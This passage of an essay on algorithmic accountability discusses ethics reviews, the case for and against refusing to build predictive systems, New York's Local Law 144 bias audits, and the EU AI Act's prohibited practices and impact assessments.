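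Surveys can provide evidence about a task. If most users of a feed want to spend less time on it, that counts against the feed because they are the people it affects. But a majority's wish to harm someone else does not count in favour of doing so.

### Reviews that become paperwork

People who propose these reviews know that organisations may produce ethics documents only for show, and Mohammad's template includes an item on this practice, known as "ethics washing". Narayanan thinks companies have already done this with algorithmic fairness, by turning criticism into vague principles that they could satisfy with technical adjustments and self-regulation. Amsterdam completed its assessments and still piloted its welfare fraud model.

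A review may be only a formality if nothing happens when it rejects a task. An ethics sheet can't compel anyone to drop a task. Nobody has to answer the 27 questions unless a regulator, a customer or a public campaign insists. Stanford's panel can hold up a grant, but not a product that a company funds with its own money.

Wang and colleagues describe three projects that did stop:

- Oregon dropped a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate, after critics accused a similar tool elsewhere of racial bias.
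- Epic, a healthcare technology company, stopped selling a general model for predicting sepsis. It had claimed that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76–83% of the time. An outside study found 63%, where guessing would get 50%.
- A proposal to allocate kidneys by how many years of life a transplant would add failed partly because patients whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of getting one, which gave them less reason to look after their kidneys.

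Critics stopped the first project by complaining about bias, and researchers stopped the second by showing that the product did not work well. Only the kidney proposal failed because of an objection to the task itself, and it did so before anyone used it. Clear examples of a review stopping a project in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. This may partly be because a company that rejects an idea at an early meeting has no reason to announce it. But people who recommend these reviews cannot yet point to a good record of results.

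### When refusal leaves worse decisions in place

If developers refuse to build a system, officials still make the decision. In a simulation that Narayanan cites, using an algorithm to choose which defendants to detain could have reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also narrowing racial disparities. Judges also rely on forecasts, so someone who opposes the algorithm because they think it is wrong to jail people on a forecast has to explain why judges should be allowed to do the same and jail more people.

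The best reply to this serious objection is to compare the system with what would happen without it. According to *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a blog post about their paper, Liu and colleagues recommend treating a new system as a policy change and testing it against the existing process, which they call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". Existing processes can be poor. The textbook's chapter on legitimacy cites research on American housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households with especially high rents, although helping such households seems closer to the purpose of housing assistance.

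The existing process is rarely the only alternative to a predictive model. Courts could help defendants attend their hearings instead of predicting who will miss them. A college or research funder could draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which Wang and colleagues suggest for cases where nobody can reliably predict who will do best. They think lotteries may be unsuitable for bail, where equal treatment matters more. A welfare office could spend the money for a model on helping more people, and Narayanan cites work by Perdomo showing that under some conditions this does more good than identifying the neediest more accurately.

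Refusal can also lead to a different project. Prospect describes a team that declined to model defendants' behaviour because it did not want to be complicit in the harm done by American prisons. The team modelled judges instead and built a tool to estimate the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. This exception is reasonable when an institution has to make the decision somehow, as courts do with defendants, but it does not apply to a decision that nobody should be making. If guards were already detaining people with cataracts, a program that detained half as many would be an improvement, but the government should release all of them.

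### Who has authority to judge a task

Disagreement about tasks would matter less if everyone agreed on who should decide. In practice, whoever writes the code often decides. Narayanan points out that engineers who choose what a public system maximises have no proper authority to do so and may choose whatever is technically convenient. Governments can also hand the decision to a company without noticing. Courts that adopted COMPAS, for example, relied on a private firm's choices about what to predict.

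Doctors and officials who allocate donated organs might want to save as many years of life as possible, but also to consider whether patients are responsible for their own illness. According to Narayanan, the move to algorithms has given priority to maximising benefits, a large change in medical ethics that seems to have happened with little public debate.

He thinks questions of this kind belong to democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. Zimmermann and two co-authors took a similar view in *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, an earlier essay that Kalbag quotes on her website. They wrote that some systems perhaps should not be deployed, however well optimised, and that such choices call for more democratic oversight by all members of society.

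A weakness of democratic approval is that most voters will never face some of the systems they approve. Dong and colleagues found that people who do not claim benefits misjudge what claimants want from AI. Narayanan acknowledges that the American public is unlikely to support some of the redistribution that fairness researchers favour, and says these researchers should try to change public opinion rather than avoid the argument. That is good advice about policies on which citizens can reasonably disagree, but a persecuted minority should not have to wait for public opinion to change.

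Someone can also have the authority to make a decision and still decide wrongly. A parliament may be entitled to choose between two ways of funding housing even if it picks the worse one, but no vote would entitle it to detain people for having cataracts. Within such limits, different people can reasonably have the final say over different tasks. Adults can decide whether to have their faces scored for beauty. A company can decide how to rank posts for adults who are free to leave, though it has a weaker claim to decide this for children. When a government uses a system on people who cannot refuse, officials should commission it only after elected representatives have heard from the people it will affect and approved the task.

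In Amsterdam, the benefit recipients who objected to the welfare fraud model had no power to stop it, and elected councillors heard about the pilot only when it was about to begin.

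## Laws that ban tasks and laws that require bias tests

Laws, unlike reviewers, can stop a system from being used. New York City lets employers use hiring software as long as an outside auditor tests it for bias. The European Union forbids some uses of AI even if they treat people equally. For example, an employer that wanted to use software to guess applicants' emotions from their faces would need an audit in New York and could not legally use the software in Paris.

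### New York City's hiring audits

New York's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

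The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) decided what the audit measures. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor also has to check combinations of sex and race. This example has only two racial groups and invented figures:

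| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.70 |

The tool selects 34% of all women and 40% of all men, so women's impact ratio is 0.85. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.85. Both figures satisfy the four-fifths rule, and only the combined categories show that the tool selects Black women much less often than everyone else.

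The employer could keep using this tool because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no particular response to a bad result (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). Publishing a ratio of 0.70 might still help rejected applicants sue under other laws. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If 20 of 2,000 applicants were Native American and the tool rejected all of them, the audit would not have to include their impact ratio.

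### What the audit does not ask

The impact ratio is a version of demographic parity. The law does not require anyone to check whether the selected applicants perform well in the job or whether the employer should be using the tool.

Suppose an employer trains a tool to reject applicants who seem likely to join a union. If union supporters are equally common in every group, all the impact ratios will be about 1. The employer could publish these results and comply with Local Law 144. Labour law might forbid the tool, but the audit would not show what the tool was for.

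The rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The required calculations are simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe software that their auditing firm built to do this. They hope other cities will learn from the law's limitations, including those in the groups it covers and the metrics it uses.

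### Whether employers comply

Few employers seem to have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another study that found 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules other conclusions. An employer can conclude that it does not need an audit if it says its recruiters give a score no more weight than a CV, and outsiders cannot easily check that claim.

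The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate reports that DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies. The comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, says that DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations.

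Better enforcement would produce more audits, and employers might drop tools with embarrassing results, but the audits would still measure the same things. A separate measure, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), goes further by ordering a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Illinois's Human Rights Act has directly prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

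### Practices the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans companies and public bodies from using AI for certain practices. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) explains that nobody can use these practices without endangering fundamental rights and European values. The Act's preamble gives more specific reasons.

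| Practice | Main reasons | Main limits on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | It undermines free choice | Applies only if significant harm is likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | It takes advantage of people who are less able to resist | Applies only if significant harm is likely |
| Social scoring | It excludes people and violates their dignity | Applies only if the resulting treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to where the data came from |
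| Predicting crime from profiling alone | People are innocent until proven guilty | Police may use AI to support an assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately for recognition databases | It adds to a feeling of mass surveillance | Does not cover targeted collection |
| Recognising emotions at work or in education | The science is weak, and employers and schools have power over people | Allows medical and safety uses |
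| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | It invites discrimination | Allows some labelling of lawfully acquired data |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | It makes people feel watched and may deter them from protesting | Allows searches for certain victims, suspects and threats |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give examples of what the EU AI Act does and does not prohibit. The guidelines are not binding, and courts may interpret the Act differently.

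The guidelines' discussion of social scoring describes a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from details such as a spouse's nationality or a claimant's behaviour on social media. This is unlawful because these details come from parts of life unrelated to the benefit. An agency may still look for fraud using relevant, lawfully collected information. That limit would not have satisfied Amsterdam's Participation Council, which objected to running an algorithm on every applicant at all.

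Whether the Act bans an emotion recognition system depends on whose emotions it infers. A call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its employees, but it may use the same software on its customers. The ban also covers job applicants, so it would prohibit an interview tool that inferred their emotions from their faces. It does not cover inferring emotions from written text, because the Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data.

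The guidelines' example of banned crime prediction is a police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban usually doesn't cover predictions of where crimes will happen. COMPAS is harder to classify because it uses past arrests as well as personal characteristics, and the Act permits some predictions of reoffending as long as they don't rely on profiling alone.

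### Reasons that better software would not answer

The Act's objections to emotion recognition at work include that the software is unreliable and may discriminate. A developer could in principle fix both faults. But the preamble also describes the software as intrusive and says that employees and students are in a weak position to refuse it, and software that read everyone's feelings perfectly would be even more intrusive.

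The reason for the ban on crime prediction does not depend on how accurate the predictions are. According to the preamble, authorities should judge people on what they have actually done, and critics of "precrime" argue the same.

Even so, the bans are harder to apply than a ratio. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, says on its page *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a feed's influence is manipulative and whether the harm it causes is significant.

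### The ban on sexual deepfakes

In July 2026 the EU added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not sell a system meant to produce such material. It also may not sell a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it, unless the company has taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks the ban only by setting out to make the material.

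The regulation's preamble says that this abuse particularly harms women, but the ban does not depend on this disparity. An app that undressed photographs of men and women equally convincingly would be just as unlawful as one that worked only on women. Consent makes the difference, so a medical program may show a patient's naked body if the patient agrees, even if it uses the same techniques as the app.

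The Commission did not propose this ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the Council and the European Parliament. In May 2026, while they were still negotiating, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said that most member states it had consulted saw no need to extend Article 5 yet. The report also set two conditions for any new ban: the practice must undermine fundamental rights or EU values in a way that Article 5 does not cover, and other EU laws must leave a gap. Article 5 is therefore not a complete list of unacceptable tasks; for example, it omits turning old people into slurry because killing them is already illegal.

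### Enforcement so far

The bans have barely been tested in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written in early 2026, found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 in the article's first year. It says that the bans became enforceable in August 2025, when countries were due to name the responsible authorities. The Commission's May report says that the enforcement rules apply from August 2026 and that countries were still choosing authorities.

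Responsibility is also divided among regulators. Ireland's plan, for instance, makes the Central Bank responsible for the practices of financial firms and the Workplace Relations Commission responsible for those of employers. The newest ban, on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, may get attention sooner. The European Commission is asking Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of apps that make sexual deepfakes, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is also taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

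### Bias as a matter of data quality

The same Act permits many other consequential tasks but classes them as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Act deals with bias in these systems mainly in Article 10, which covers data. Developers must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's rights, and take steps to correct them.

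Article 10 names no fairness metric and sets no threshold, so developers can choose a measure that suits the system, but they may also choose one that makes it look fairer than it is. The requirements go beyond the balance of groups in the data, since developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A company that used the cost of care to represent patients' health would have to write that down, which might prompt someone to question it.

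Testing for bias can require data on race, religion or health, which European law normally restricts. The 2026 amendment lets more organisations use such data for this purpose if no other data would be enough, and they must delete it afterwards. Under the amendment, this permission creates no new duty to test for bias.

Under Article 10, whether data are representative depends on whom the developer intends to use the system on, and the article contains no test of whether that intention is good. Legislators made that judgement in general terms when they decided which tasks to ban and which to regulate. The rules for the high-risk tasks listed above were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

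### Assessments that ask why

A government can also require officials to justify each system, which is a middle option between a ban and a bias test. The Dutch government commissioned a method for this from researchers at Utrecht University, who published the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA, or human rights and algorithms impact assessment) in 2021. In the first part, headed "why", officials have to state the problem they want to solve, the goal of the algorithm, the public values at stake and the legal basis for using it. The later parts cover the data, the algorithm and its use.

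In the last part of the IAMA, officials identify which human rights the algorithm affects and how seriously. They then ask whether it would achieve its goal, whether a less intrusive method would work as well, and whether the benefit is worth the intrusion. If the algorithm fails any of these tests, that is a reason to stop, even if it treats all groups alike.

In 2022 the Dutch parliament asked the government to make such assessments compulsory for algorithms that judge people. Completing one does not necessarily stop a project, since Amsterdam had an IAMA for Smart Check and still ran the pilot. In the Algorithm Register, the city describes the IAMA and its other assessments as showing how far it could reduce the risks and which would remain. That is useful to know, but it takes for granted that the project will go ahead.

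The AI Act has its own fundamental rights impact assessment, in Article 27. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to do one. Before using a high-risk system, these organisations have to describe:

- how and how often they will use it;
- whom it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
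- how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong.

Article 27 does not require an organisation to explain why it wants an algorithm. A welfare office could honestly complete every part of the Article 27 assessment without considering whether it should profile claimants. It would probably have to consider this elsewhere, because EU data protection law requires organisations to assess whether risky uses of personal data are necessary and proportionate. The amended AI Act lets organisations refer to that data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

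The Article 27 duty begins in December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft questionnaire for the duty in November. Organisations will have to send the results to a regulator but do not need its approval before they start. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, so it could still add a question about the reasons for using AI.

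### Companies that forbid uses of their products

Companies can also forbid tasks. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies closely follow Article 5 but apply to its customers worldwide. They prohibit social scoring, inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting solely from someone's personal traits or profile that they will commit a crime.

A company can act faster than a legislature and can close a customer's account without going to court. But it has to notice the violation, and the customer may be able to switch to a model that anyone can download and run privately. A company can also reverse its own policies, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google didn't need a vote from anyone outside the company to do this, whereas weakening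 Article 5 would require new legislation.

### Too narrow or too blunt

Critics of Article 5 object most to its exceptions for the police. Police can use live face recognition to look for a missing person, prevent an imminent attack or find someone suspected of a serious crime, if national law allows it and a court or an independent authority authorises it. They can use face recognition more freely on recorded footage. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security or defence. Campaigners such as European Digital Rights wanted a complete ban on face recognition in public.

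There is a strong case for looking for an abducted child this way. But the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past, so the exception allows much of the surveillance that the ban was meant to prevent. Requiring a judge's permission limits how often this happens but does little to protect passers-by once permission is granted.

Other gaps come from the wording. The ban on predicting crime applies to predictions based "solely" on profiling, so a police force might try to escape it by adding one trivial fact about each person, but the Commission's guidelines require any added facts to be real, substantial and meaningful. The ban on inferring union membership covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces, so Article 5 would not stop the New York employer's tool if it worked from CVs.

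Some people and organisations the Commission consulted wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration too. The Commission replied that it had no evidence that the rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect people there. This is a weak reply, because those rules do not yet apply, so nobody could have gathered such evidence. A better argument for waiting is that a ban is hard to reverse, but a migrant at a border is at least as badly placed to refuse emotion recognition as an employee is.

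A ban can also be too broad. Under the guidelines, employers may not use emotion recognition to detect burnout or depression, even though it might help some employees get treatment. The exception for medical uses does not cover general monitoring at work. Employees who want such help can still get it from a doctor, who does not decide promotions. The ban is therefore less convenient for willing employees, but a rule based on consent would leave the others having to explain their refusal to their employer.
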